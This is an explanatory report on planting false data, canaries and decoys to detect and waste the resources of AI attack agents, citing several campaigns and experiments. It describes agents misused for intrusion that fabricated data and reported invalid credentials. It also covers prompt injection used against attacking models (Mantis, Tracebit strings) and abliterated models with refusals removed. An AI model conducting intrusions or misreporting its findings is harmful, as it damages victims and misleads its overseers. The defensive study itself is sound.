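# Planting false data to waste the resources of AI attack agents

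## How an AI attack agent works and what false data can change

To defend a computer network with false data, a defender leaves believable but false content, such as a file, log, password or service reply, where an intruder will read it and act on it. Security teams have used this method against human intruders for decades. Some now want to use it against AI attack agents, which are language models that run tools in a loop to break into systems, choosing each step from the results of earlier ones. The defender changes only part of what the agent reads, not its model or software.

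A decoy is any fake asset, from a single file to a whole server, placed only for attackers to find. A honeypot is a decoy system or service that an attacker can interact with while the defender watches. A canary, sometimes called a honeytoken, is a decoy credential, file or record that raises an alert when someone uses it. Legitimate users have no reason to access any of these, so even a single access is worth investigating.

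The best-known precedent involves a human attacker. In 1987 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who ran computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, had been watching an intruder for months, but the man never stayed connected long enough for telephone engineers to trace the call. Stoll wrote files about an invented missile-defence network and left them where the intruder would look. The intruder stayed connected to read them, and the engineers traced the call to Hanover, in West Germany. Stoll told the story in *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989). The files worked because the intruder thought they were worth his time; they did nothing to his computer. Only experiments can settle whether attack agents have a comparable weakness.

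### The loop

An attack agent consists of a language model, which only produces text, and a program around it called the harness, which runs commands and keeps a record. The operator gives the harness a goal, for example to gain administrator rights on a company's network. The harness sends the model this goal and a list of tools, such as a port scanner, a command line and a browser. The model writes a plan and a request to run one of the tools, and the harness runs it. The target may return a list of open ports, the contents of a file or an error message. The harness adds this text to the record and sends the record back to the model, which uses it to write the next request.

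Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, compress this into three repeating steps (planning, execution, analysis of the response) and write one turn roughly as follows:

*A*(*obj*, *env*ₜ, *t*) → *env*ₜ₊₁

An attack agent *A* pursues an objective *obj* against a target whose systems are in state *env*ₜ at turn *t*. Each turn, the agent chooses an action that moves the systems to their next state. The defender owns the target and so controls part of *env*ₜ. Planting false data replaces *env*ₜ with an altered version, *D*(*env*ₜ), but doesn't change the agent, its objective or how it chooses actions.

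The same expression shows the limit of the method. False data cannot remove a real weakness, and an agent that reaches one can use it no matter how many decoys there are. Removing weaknesses is a separate job, called hardening.

Researchers often speak of what an agent believes about a network. Belief here means the text in the record combined with the model's general knowledge of how networks tend to look. False data goes into the record, but the model can use its general knowledge to recognize that the data may be false.

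The loop ends when the agent reaches its objective or a limit set by the operator, such as a number of turns or a length of time. A defender can use up the turns with a long series of false leads, or plant convincing fake data, such as a file of invented customer records, that may lead the agent to report success and stop. The fake data works only until someone examines it.

### What there is to waste

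A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time. This limit is its context window. Providers measure text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of one, and they charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Because the harness sends the record again at every turn, text that the agent read early keeps costing money later. If the goal and instructions take *p* tokens and each turn adds *r* more, then after *n* turns the model has read

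*np* + *rn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. The part that grows with the square of *n* soon dominates. With *r* at 1,000, fifty turns produce about 1.2 million tokens of re-read results. Ten further turns on a false lead bring the figure to about 1.8 million, so a fifth more turns means 44 percent more reading. Real bills grow more slowly than this, since providers discount repeated text and many harnesses cut old results or replace them with summaries.

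Once the context window is full, some text must be cut, and a long false result can displace a true one. Pasquini and colleagues built a fake file server that could return thousands of names in response to a simple request for a directory listing, enough to fill the window.

Time and tool calls are limited too. If an operator allows an agent two hundred tool calls and twenty go to a decoy, a tenth of them are wasted, whatever the tokens cost. Each call also leaves traces on the network, so a well-funded group that may not care much about the bill still has good reason to limit how long it stays exposed.

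### Attack agents in use

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected a campaign against roughly thirty organisations by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to do 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and broke into a handful of the targets. The agents took credentials from internal systems and tried them on the other systems they had discovered. They also reported obtaining credentials that did not work and occasionally made up data.

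Human operators kept a few decisions for themselves, including whether to use stolen credentials to move deeper into a network. In one worked example from Anthropic, the agents needed one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the human needed two to ten minutes to review and approve. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, a commentary by a company that tests AI systems under attack conditions, points out that people had to check whether credentials worked, which slowed the campaign. GTG-1002 was therefore already losing time to false credentials that no defender had planted. A planted password gives the operators one more credential to check, and their attention is the scarcest resource in such an operation. But because they were already checking credentials, a planted password also has to get past those checks.

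The second case is faster and larger. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) concerns ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its faults. ARTEX directs a team of agents and works with any model. A group aligned with the Chinese state, tracked by Microsoft as Storm-0940, used it in an attack through ConnectWise, a company whose backup service has access to its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that the group reached more than 2,250 tenants, or separate customer environments, at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Microsoft did not say how many customers the group compromised. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks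 on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, relates from the same Microsoft report that most of the targeting failed, but that in several instances the attackers went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. By 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed six groups that had abused the tool.

False data drains an agent's budget only where the model itself has to read something and decide what to do. In the Storm-0940 campaign, the group spent four days guessing passwords at eight organisations and collected more than 151,000 failed logins, according to Kapko. Nearly 98 percent of the activity met a locked account, Greig adds. The failures don't seem to have delayed the group, which turned to ConnectWise the next day. At 2,900 attempts a minute, an ordinary script was almost certainly doing the guessing, with no model reading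 each reply, and such failures use almost no resources.

### One planted password

Suppose a defender adds a settings file to a real web server. The file lists a database server, a username and a password, but the database server is a decoy and the password doesn't give access to anything. An attack agent has just gained access to the web server.

1. The agent lists the directories and finds the file's name among several hundred others. It may never open the file, in which case the password has no effect at all.

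2. The agent opens the file, and the harness copies its contents into the record. Here the agent could look for signs of use: whether any program on the server loads this file, whether the server has ever connected to that address, whether the file's date and style match its neighbours.

3. The model weighs the password against its other leads and plans a login. It could put the password aside in favour of something better. In an operation run like GTG-1002, a human would also have a chance to reject the credential at about this stage.

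4. The agent connects. The decoy answers as a database would, and the defender receives an alert. Before connecting, the agent could have consulted some independent record, such as the company's own list of machines, to see whether the server has a role. Once connected, it can compare the decoy's replies with those of genuine database software.

5. The login fails. The error message fits several explanations: the password is out of date, the user name has changed, the server accepts logins only from certain machines. The agent could take the failure as a reason to doubt the file and drop the lead. Or it could try variants of the password, then other user names, then the same password on other servers, and collect a fresh failure each time.

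6. The agent gives up or reaches its limit. If its notes say "database password found" and omit the failures, another agent, or the same one in a later session, can begin again at step 3. Recording only those credentials that have worked would prevent this.

The early steps match what attackers do with real secrets. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes ARTEX agents that searched GitHub, the code-hosting site, for OAuth application secrets, which work like passwords that one program presents to another. Agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the organisations that owned them. The note-taking at step 6 has also occurred in a real attack. According to Anthropic, Claude kept structured files of harvested credentials during the GTG-1002 campaign, and these files let operators resume work after interruptions and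 hand it to one another.

Step 5 is the uncertain step. A single failed login uses up a turn or two, and a sensible agent can stop there. Whether the agent wastes more than that depends on how it responds to the failure and whether the defender has left anything else for it to pursue.

### Wasted effort, diversion and detection

A defender may want any of three effects from that password. Wasted effort means the agent spends tokens, time or tool calls on something worthless. Diversion means it passes over a real target, because a decoy drew it away or because false data made the target look empty, patched or unimportant. Detection means the defender learns of the intrusion.

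A decoy can easily achieve one of these effects without the others. Detection requires the agent to touch the decoy only once, even if it recognises the decoy a second later. Wasting the agent's effort requires it to keep working on the decoy. Diversion is the hardest to establish, because an agent can spend an hour on a decoy and still find the real database afterwards. Parallel work makes diversion even harder to establish. Microsoft, in a passage that Greig quotes, warns that agents can "attempt multiple breach paths simultaneously". If twenty agents are searching a network and a decoy occupies one of them, the other nineteen continue searching.

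Delay and detection help each other. If an attacker can gain privileged access within three hours, an hour the attacker spends on a decoy equals a third of the time the defender has to respond. But that hour mostly postpones the loss if nobody has noticed the intrusion.

### Prompt injection and refusal strings

Two other defences also put text in an agent's path, and it is easy to confuse them with false data.

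Prompt injection gives a model instructions disguised as data. An early defensive example is Mantis, which Pasquini and colleagues built in 2024. Mantis ran decoy services with obvious flaws, such as a file server that let anyone log in and a web page with a badly protected database. When an agent exploited a flaw, which was good evidence of hostile intent, Mantis put an instruction in the reply, formatted so that a terminal or browser would not display it. One kind of instruction led the agent to run a command that gave the defender control of the attacker's machine. Another sent the agent into a fake file system with endless directories. Pasquini and colleagues reported success rates above 95 percent against agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

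Mantis depends on the model following an instruction in a tool's output, whereas false data makes a claim about the network and leaves the agent to draw the conclusion. Parts of Mantis fall between the two. It could add a note to a server's banner, the line in which a service identifies itself, saying that the service had a certain flaw. Pasquini and colleagues concede that this may not count as prompt injection, since the note contains nothing to execute. The endless directories were also false data, but Mantis repeated its instruction to keep exploring with every listing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fake names from that of the instruction.

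The other related technique uses the model's own safety measures. Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, argues that detecting an attack does not stop it. Its *Context Bombs* (2026) proposes hiding a short string in a canary, so that when an agent reads it, the model's safety guardrails trip and the attack halts. Tracebit credits the idea to malware authors, who had already planted text in their code to disable AI tools that inspect it. Over 152 attack runs with five leading models, Tracebit found that one such string in a decoy secret cut the agents' success by roughly 90 percent. The most capable agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, gained administrator rights in 93 percent of runs without the string and in none with it.

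Those effects are far larger than anyone should expect from one false password, but they depend on the agent's model having a guardrail to trigger. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, a follow-up of September 2026, explains that the first strings targeted checks that model providers run outside the model, on its inputs and outputs. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately can leave those checks out. The strings failed to stop agents on one such model, Qwen3.8-27B, and on an "abliterated" copy, whose makers had altered the model's weights to make refusals less likely. Tracebit then wrote a new string that stopped both in initial tests. It used prompt injection, so it depends on the model obeying the injected instructions instead of on a guardrail.

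False data can work even on an agent that has no guardrails and ignores every instruction it finds in a file, because the agent must still read the file to learn what is in it. It does require that the agent have no easy way to find out the truth, or fail to use one. More capable models may well get better at detecting false data, by checking more or by noticing details that do not fit, but they will still have to read the target's systems to attack them.

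### Why defenders expect it to work

In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), Ee, Rosen and colleagues consider what would follow if AI systems could run whole campaigns at the level of the best criminal or state-affiliated hacking groups. Their proposed countermeasures include honeypots for agents. They expect these to give an early measure of how common such agents have become, alert defenders when one enters a network, and record how it behaves. They also expect honeypots to force attackers to spend resources verifying that their targets are genuine.

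That last argument holds even for an agent that suspects a trap. If an agent finds forty credentials and can tell that some are false but not which ones, it has to check all forty, including the real ones. If each check takes three tool calls, a few planted passwords can lead it to make 120 calls before it has logged in anywhere. The argument fails if the checks take almost no time or compute, or if the false credentials share a flaw that makes them easy to spot.

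Ee and colleagues are much less optimistic about using adversarial text, including prompt injection, against an attacker's model. They call it a "speculative moonshot" because a defender facing an unknown agent may have only brief contact with it and no chance to try different wordings, and because developers keep making their models harder to manipulate. They add that the defender must guess where the agent will go to place the text where it will be read. Decoys have the same problem, as step 1 of the password's journey shows, but a defender can make up for some wrong guesses by scattering many of them.

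They say that many of the countermeasures they list remain "largely theoretical or untested". They cite two experimental studies as preliminary support for agent honeypots: Perry, in which attack agents spent about 90 percent of their commands on decoys, and Mirage, in which deceptive files disrupted automated planners. They also read the research as suggesting that decoys must react to the attacker to stop an attack, and that fixed decoys only delay it. Although the agents in Perry wasted most of their commands, the 90 percent figure does not show what they achieved with the rest.

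## Fake credentials and files as bait

A planted password works only if an agent reads it and then tries it. The chance that any piece of bait works is therefore the chance that an agent reads it multiplied by the chance that an agent acts on it after reading it. Researchers can measure the second chance much more easily, because they can show bait to a model and ask what it would attack. The first may matter more in a working network. If 90 percent of agents would try a password after reading it, but only 20 percent open the file that holds it, the password catches 18 percent of them.

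How valuable the bait looks and how well it fits the agent's goal mainly affect *s*. Where the bait sits relative to the agent's current route affects *r*, and often *s* as well, because an agent that already has a working key has little use for another.

### Value and fit

The most detailed figures on the apparent value of bait come from a study of people. In *Honeyquest*, Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) showed 47 volunteers short text snapshots of a computer system, such as a directory listing. The volunteers marked the lines they would attack and the lines they would avoid as traps. They marked a planted file named private-key.pem for attack in 66 percent of answers, keys.json in 52 percent and SPAM_list.pdf in 17 percent.

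In a study by Kahlhofer and colleagues, participants marked a file named passwords.txt as a target in 46 percent of answers and as a trap in 49 percent. The researchers also planted an address that seemed to accept log messages, but hardly anyone marked it as either. They concluded that bait for humans should be neither too obvious nor too well hidden.

A file that is very useful to one attacker can be useless to another. An agent told to gain administrator rights can use a private key but not a customer list, while an agent told to steal customer data would want the list. The model rereads its goal at every turn and can compare each new lead with it. Defenders rarely know an intruder's goal in advance, but keys and passwords are a fairly safe choice of bait because almost any goal requires more access than the intruder starts with.

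### Twenty-one models take the same test

In *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) gave the same 174 snapshots to 21 language models from ten providers. All three researchers work at Horizon3. Horizon3 and Tracebit sell security products, so both have a commercial interest in the results of such tests.

Of the 174 snapshots, 71 contained a trap, 23 contained only a real weakness and 80 contained neither. The snapshots took four forms: file listings, settings files from a web server, the headers a server sends with its replies, and logs of requests to a web application. Each model returned its marks in a single reply, and it had taken the bait if it marked the planted line for attack. The 21 models each went through all the snapshots three times, making 10,962 decisions in total.

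*Hacking the Hackers*, Horizon3's white paper on the study, gives these rates for taking bait:

| Type of snapshot | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| File listings | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings files | 87% | 54% |
| Reply headers | 84% | 36% |
| Request logs | 70% | 30% |
| All | 78.5% | 37% |

Every model exceeded the human average. Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest rate, at 61 percent, and four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, tied for the highest, at 92 percent.

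The human figures come from Kahlhofer and colleagues, and the comparison is rougher than it looks. *Hacking the Hackers* describes the 47 volunteers as red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them, but 12 were hacking-competition players and 35 were security professionals, most of whom build security products. Half of the volunteers answered 59 snapshots or fewer, and the median answer took 19 seconds. They were competent, but they worked quickly and had no prize for a correct answer, so the 37 percent is weak evidence of what a professional intruder with more time would do.

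A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a mistake. In the original set, private-key.pem and backup.tar.gz each appear as a real weakness in some snapshots and as a trap in others. People marked the key for attack in 67 percent of answers when it was real and 66 percent when it was planted, and they marked the backup file in 61 percent of answers in both cases. They could not have told from a file listing whether either file was real or planted. Kahlhofer and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the labels as a record of what the designer intended.

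The models saw the same snapshots as people and marked traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate (78.5 and 77.6 percent), while people marked 37 and 44 percent. *Hacking the Hackers* presents it as two separate findings that models are better attackers and easier to fool, but these are probably largely the same finding. The models mark attractive lines about twice as often as people do, and some of those lines are traps. A model that marked more of everything would score high on both measures. The white paper gives no rate for harmless lines, which would help show whether the models judged well or just marked more lines. Even people marked something for attack in 44 percent of answers about harmless snapshots, and some told the researchers afterwards that they had thought it "better [to] mark too much than too little".

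Horizon3 advises defenders to make bait conspicuous and plant it everywhere, because models took obvious credential and key bait 83 to 100 percent of the time. The white paper contrasts this with humans, who "recognize" such bait 46 to 66 percent of the time, but those two numbers match the rates at which people marked passwords.txt and private-key.pem for attack. People therefore often took the obvious bait too, though less often than models did. The advice still seems reasonable for models.

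### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

Prinos and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for cases in which a model had identified a trap. The models went on to attack 73.4 percent of those traps and avoided 20 percent. One model called a file named passwords.txt an obvious honeypot and explained that legitimate users never choose such conspicuous names, but still marked it for attack.

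Models that named traps more often were no better at resisting them. Claude Opus 4.8 named a trap in 98 percent of its reasoning and attacked 73 percent of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick named one in 10 percent and attacked 68 percent. Across the 21 models, the rank correlation between naming traps and attacking them was +0.08 (*p* = 0.73), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This comparison between models does not show whether a given model is more careful with the particular lines it suspects. The closest evidence is the 73.4 percent figure, which is only about five points below the rate for all traps.

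How far that number can be trusted depends on what counts as naming a trap, and other examples in the white paper are less clear than the one about passwords.txt. Kimi K2.5 called lines 11 and 12 of a snapshot "classic honeypot-style canaries", and the white paper counts it as right about both. It then attacked line 10, another trap, which it had mistaken for a real target. Claude Opus 4.7 considered that a server banner advertising a 1990s version of Apache might be a honeypot, but judged it "worth probing". That banner counts as a real weakness in the original set, so probing it was correct. If the count includes many cases like Kimi's, it overstates how often models attack a line they have identified as false. The task also asked for trap marks, so models had a reason to discuss traps in nearly every answer, whether or not they had noticed anything.

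*Hacking the Hackers* concludes that more capable models are no harder to fool, but its figures for successive versions are mixed. The rate of taking bait fell from 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77 percent for Opus 4.7 and 73 percent for Opus 4.8, and from 82 percent for GPT-5.4 to 72 percent for GPT-5.5. It rose from 61 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92 percent for Kimi K2.5. Declines in two of three model families do not establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the newest models behave like the 21 in the study.

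An earlier result conflicts with this. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026), an independent commentary on the study, notes that Tracebit warned agents in a live test that decoys might be present, and that the warning sharply cut their success, including that of Claude Opus 4.7. Prinos and colleagues also noticed the conflict and asked for further work on it. The tests differ in environment, wording and type of bait, any of which could be responsible. Another possible reason is that a suspicious agent in a live attack may give up a lead or stop altogether, whereas a model that is only filling in marks can voice its suspicion and attack anyway without consequences. Even for an agent that does face consequences, trying suspected bait can still be a reasonable gamble.

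### Why marks cannot measure wasted time

Defenders hope that an attacker who takes the decoy will miss the real weakness next to it. Kahlhofer and colleagues tested this by showing people a snapshot with a real weakness and, separately, the same snapshot with a trap added. People marked the real weakness 87 times without the trap and 68 times with it, a drop of 22 percent that chance is unlikely to explain (*p* = 0.0013). Two of the five kinds of trap, a fake developer token and a header pointing to a fake server, accounted for most of the drop. The other three had no significant effect by themselves.

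The models showed no such fall. *Hacking the Hackers* reports a change of +9.9 percent, which was not statistically significant. By the human study's convention, a positive change means slightly more marks on the real weakness. The white paper attributes the result to agents working in parallel, pursuing the bait and the real target at the same time.

That may well be true of some agents, but nothing in this test ran in parallel. As hrbrmstr points out, each model got one fixed prompt and one turn, with no tools and no memory. It could mark every promising line, and a second mark took no more effort than the first. People could also mark as many lines as they wanted, but a trap could distract them, probably because they had limited patience. The comparison therefore shows that an extra line of text does not stop a model from noticing a real weakness. An agent that uses up limited resources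 on each attempt could still be diverted.

Suppose an agent has 20 tool calls left and marks two leads, a real weakness that takes 12 calls to exploit and a decoy that uses up 10 before the agent gives up. If it starts with the decoy, it has only 10 calls left for the real weakness and runs out before it finishes. The decoy makes no difference if the agent exploits the real weakness first. Honeyquest would record the same two marks in both cases and no diversion in either.

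The order of attempts therefore matters a lot, and at least for people, it did not favour the defender. When volunteers marked several lines for attack and one was a trap, they ranked the trap first only 36 percent of the time. An attacker who works down such a list and stops at the first success will often not reach the trap.

Wasted time is even harder to measure with a questionnaire. Most of the waste from a false password comes after the first failed login, but no login fails in a questionnaire, so the model never has to decide whether to persist. Prinos and colleagues left out planning and tools on purpose, to isolate the model's judgement, and according to hrbrmstr they call for follow-up tests with full agents. They measured *s* on the model's first reading of the bait, with *r* fixed at 1.

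### Bait beside the route

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small imitation of a record-storage service and gave an agent tools, a budget and a choice of routes. The agent's objective was to export the protected records, which required a valid key. The service had one real weakness, a debug page that revealed the key to anyone who opened it. Programmers use such pages to find faults and sometimes forget to close them.

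In his first study, Ghifiardi left the leak open and put two decoys near it: a backup file containing a canary key, and an old internal interface advertised in two public files. In a second version, the interface was an adaptive decoy that answered every request with a pointer to another page. Using the canary key, or touching decoys twelve times, would end the session.

The agent never requested a decoy. It ran on a model with 9.7 billion parameters, small enough for a private machine. With either set of decoys, it opened the debug page, took the real key and exported the records in six requests and about a minute. It failed only in the session without decoys, where it also found the key but kept trying the wrong address for the export until its three minutes ran out.

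Ghifiardi ran each of the three versions once and treats the result as a counterexample, not a comparison. The two sessions with decoys amount to roughly one observation, because they used the same random seed and the same 8,030 tokens, as one would expect if the agent never reached the part that differed. That is still enough to show that an agent with a working route can ignore bait beside it. The canary key might have been irresistible to any model that read it, but here *r* was zero.

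Placing bait beside the real target sometimes helps. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on honeypots for AI attackers, cites AgentTrap, which Wang and colleagues built the same year. AgentTrap places decoy addresses beside the vulnerable one, and it reduced the share of successful attacks from 95.8 to 79.2 percent. About five out of six of the attacks that would have succeeded without it still succeeded.

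### Bait in place of the leak

In his second study, Ghifiardi put the bait on the debug page that the agent was already visiting. The page now returned a canary key instead of the real one. When an agent used the canary key, the gateway in front of the service blocked it for 15 minutes, even if it then presented a valid key. He also tested a hardened version without the debug page and a baseline that still leaked the real key. A model with 4 billion parameters attacked each version 20 times, with at most eight requests per session.

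| Debug page | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed (hardening alone) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Returns a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Ghifiardi compared the sessions in matched sets that shared a random seed. In all 20 sets, the agent succeeded against the leak and failed against the version with the canary. If the protection had made no difference, the probability of all 20 differences going the same way, in either direction, would be 2 × (½)²⁰, or about two in a million. The hardened version and the one with the canary did not differ in thefts.

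In the one session where the canary did not lead to a cut-off, the agent opened the debug page but sent a key the service did not recognise. It spent the rest of its turns requesting a page that did not exist. It stole nothing, so counting only thefts would have made this session look like a success for the decoy.

The comparison with hardening is the most valuable part of the study, because many tests of decoys lack one. Thefts fell from 20 to 0 when the canary was added and the real key removed, but removing the key was enough to cause that drop. Without the hardened version for comparison, a reader would credit the canary.

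The experiment could not show whether decoys prevent thefts that hardening misses. The service had a single weakness, and once Ghifiardi closed it, the agent had no other way to the records. Hardening had already brought thefts to zero, so the canary could not lower them further. In a real network, defenders can only remove the weaknesses they know about, and a canary might prevent a theft by getting an intruder cut off before it finds the others. Testing this would require leaving a second, harder weakness open and measuring how often the agent reaches it under each version of the defence.

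The 19 of 20 result also needs some care because Ghifiardi told the agent which pages to explore and where the export was, so it was almost bound to open the debug page. He says the study measures how an agent exploits a known weakness, not how it discovers one. A very small model with eight requests may also be less likely than a large one to check a key before using it. Even with zero thefts in 20 sessions, the true theft rate could be as high as 16 percent. Because the agent was allowed so few requests, the bait could waste little of its effort.

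Still, the two studies together support putting bait where an attacker has to look. The best place may be a weakness that the defender has just fixed. Kahlhofer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying people, who attacked real weaknesses somewhat more often than traps. The researchers suggested imitating real weaknesses and pointed to earlier work on "honeypatching", which means repairing a flaw while the system goes on answering as if the flaw were still there. However, harmless software may look in the same places. In a later test by Ghifiardi, a legitimate AI agent took the canary key and lost its access.

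### ARTEX and the canaries

Small models on an imitation service are very different from the tools that attackers now use. In November 2026 Tracebit tested ARTEX, the open-source framework used in the ConnectWise attack, in a copy of a company's Amazon Web Services cloud account. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* covers 59 runs with six models, all using a modified version of ARTEX called AntiFox. The agents began with limited permissions, and the account contained real routes to higher privileges and protected data. Tracebit added canaries and nine other traps.

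Agents touched a canary in all 59 runs.

| Model | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |

This is strong evidence that canaries can detect such agents early. A responder can start with the account identified in the alert. Tracebit contrasts the alert with an intrusion investigated by Google, in which an ARTEX agent attacking one web application produced 240 log entries, all mixed in with ordinary traffic.

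It is much weaker evidence that the agents found the canaries attractive. ARTEX searches widely. In another of Google's cases, an agent listed more than 110,000 accounts, machines and other objects in a company's directory. A progress panel that Tracebit published shows that ARTEX had tested 248 of 349 assets, or 71 percent. If an agent picked its 71 percent at random, it would miss all three canaries in a set of three with probability 0.29³, or about 2.4 percent, and all five in a set of five with probability 0.2 percent. Even an agent with no preference for bait would therefore be expected to have a touch rate close to 100 percent. Thorough searching pushes *r* towards 1 even when the decoy is barely tempting.

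An agent may also touch the bait only briefly. It may read a fake secret, record it among several hundred other findings, and then take a real route it would have taken anyway. In the median run, GLM-5.3 agents met their first canary within three minutes, yet more than half of their runs still reached an objective.

Agents reached an objective in 11 of the 59 runs, compared with 58 of 60 runs without canaries or traps. But Tracebit had added all the defenses at once, including a fake report that described genuinely vulnerable resources as honeypots, so the drop can't be attributed to the canaries. Another Tracebit experiment makes it unlikely that they contributed much. *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) studied seven models in the same kind of environment, with ordinary canaries already in the baseline. Agents reached an objective in 70 of the 71 baseline runs, and in 41 of them they did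 so within five minutes.

When canaries are used alone, most of the benefit depends on how defenders respond to the alert. *Context Bomb Canaries* (Cox, 2026) describes an earlier Tracebit test of ten models. The best model took a critical action after 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave defenders a head start of about eight minutes. The agent keeps working during those minutes. To show that a canary also changed the agent's decisions, an experimenter would need to do matched runs with and without it, count the calls each agent spent on the false credential after first touching it, and compare the routes the agents took afterwards.

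## False leads that consume time and money

A fake password usually wastes only a turn or two, because the failed login gives the agent a reason to stop. To use up more of the agent's budget, a defender needs a false lead, which is a worthless task that looks promising. The agent has to see some progress and never get a result that shows the task is hopeless. One example is an encrypted backup with nothing useful inside. After an hour of guessing passwords, the agent still cannot tell whether more guesses would open a valuable file.

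### Why an agent keeps going

Suppose an agent pages through what looks like an archive of old settings files, hoping to find an administrator's key. If the archive is real, each page has a chance *h* of containing the key. If it is false, no page does. Let *q* be the probability, before the agent starts, that the archive is real. After *n* pages without a key, that probability has fallen to

*q*(1 − *h*)ⁿ / [*q*(1 − *h*)ⁿ + 1 − *q*]

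Suppose an agent starts out believing that an archive is equally likely to be real or false, and that 1 percent of the pages in a real archive contain something useful. After the agent reads 100 pages with nothing useful in them, the probability that the archive is real drops to 27 percent, and after 300 it drops to about 5 percent. The probability falls slowly because an empty page is almost as likely in a real archive as in a false one.

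An agent has reason to keep reading as long as the chance of finding the key on the next page, multiplied by the key's value, exceeds the price of reading the page. If the key is worth $100 and a page costs one cent, that stays true for about 457 pages. An agent that reads 400 worthless pages hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since each page cost so little compared with the key's value.

Partial progress makes the agent slower to give up. If the agent finds half a key or opens the first of several encrypted files, the result matches what a real archive would produce, so the probability stays high. The defender leaves out a final page or a message that the file is damaged, because either would let the agent drop the lead at once. Language models don't work through this formula, but they do weigh the results in their record, so the defender keeps those results ambiguous.

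A limited context window can also help the defender. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, proposes trapping attack agents in loops, one of several defences that exploit weaknesses such as limited memory. Once a harness has cut the oldest results from the record, the model may be unable to detect that it is repeating a loop.

### What each kind of lead uses up

In October 2026 Tracebit published an experiment on nine ways to mislead attack agents. It calls all nine Context Bombs, a name it first used for strings that trigger a model's safety guardrails. Most of the new techniques use false documents, service replies and apparent routes of attack, and several are meant mainly to waste the agents' effort.

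**Staged encryption** nests encrypted files inside one another to draw the agent into cracking each one by trying passwords until one works. This takes hours of processor time but few tokens, because an ordinary program does the guessing while the model waits. Each file opened looks like progress and encourages the agent to continue. If a defender nests four files that each take half an hour to crack, the agent opens three and spends two hours in total before finding that the fourth is worthless.

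**An endless series of records** mostly uses up tokens and tool calls. The agent queries a service, gets a page of results with a pointer to the next page, and then requests that page. If the model reads every page, its context window gradually fills up.

**Lossy password recovery** leaves the agent with an incomplete password. If three characters are missing and each could be any of 62 letters and digits, the agent has 238,328 passwords to try, which a program can test quickly against a file. With four missing, it has almost 15 million. If the agent has to try them on a login page instead, every guess takes a request and leaves a trace.

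**A slow recovery service** delays the agent and makes it retry. The retries can be surprisingly expensive. If the record already holds 100,000 tokens, the harness sends all of them to the model again with each one-line reply that the job is still running. An agent that sleeps for ten minutes between retries avoids most of this cost, but not the delay.

**Paced replies**, which Tracebit calls request pacing, limit how fast a service answers. They waste the attacking agent's time but little else. Real services also limit requests, so a slow reply is weak evidence of a trap.

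Two of the nine techniques have other purposes. A fake penetration-test report steers agents away from real targets, and "Grandstanding" is meant to persuade an agent to disclose its access and intentions.

All these traps are cheap to run. Tracebit's lures are fixed in advance, so the defender doesn't pay for tokens when an agent works on them, as it would with a honeypot in which a model writes every reply.

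### Nine techniques against seven models

Tracebit ran the experiment in copies of a company's Amazon Web Services account. Each agent received two hours, the same investigation task and an identity with few permissions. The nine objectives it could reach covered reading protected data, running code and gaining higher privileges. The baseline already contained ordinary canaries, so the results measure what the nine techniques add to canaries, not to an undefended account.

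Tracebit tested seven models: Astra, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Opus, GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. It ran each model against the baseline, each of the nine techniques alone, and all nine together. Tracebit completed 773 runs, about ten for each of the 77 combinations. It excluded runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the model's provider or a technical failure, so none of these count as successes for the defence.

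Tracebit's range, the Deception Factory, can hold 120 environments at once, each with about 300 cloud resources. Its most complex scenario imitates a pharmaceutical company, with several routes from a limited foothold to sensitive data. Without deception, an agent takes about 15 to 20 minutes to compromise the company fully. While Tracebit was building the range, agents detected that the cloud was fake, found footholds left by earlier agents, and completed attacks that the scoring program missed. Tracebit now starts every run in a blank environment and compares each technique with a control that uses the same model, provider, prompt and time limit.

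Adding all nine techniques had a large effect.

| Measure | Canaries only | All nine techniques added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
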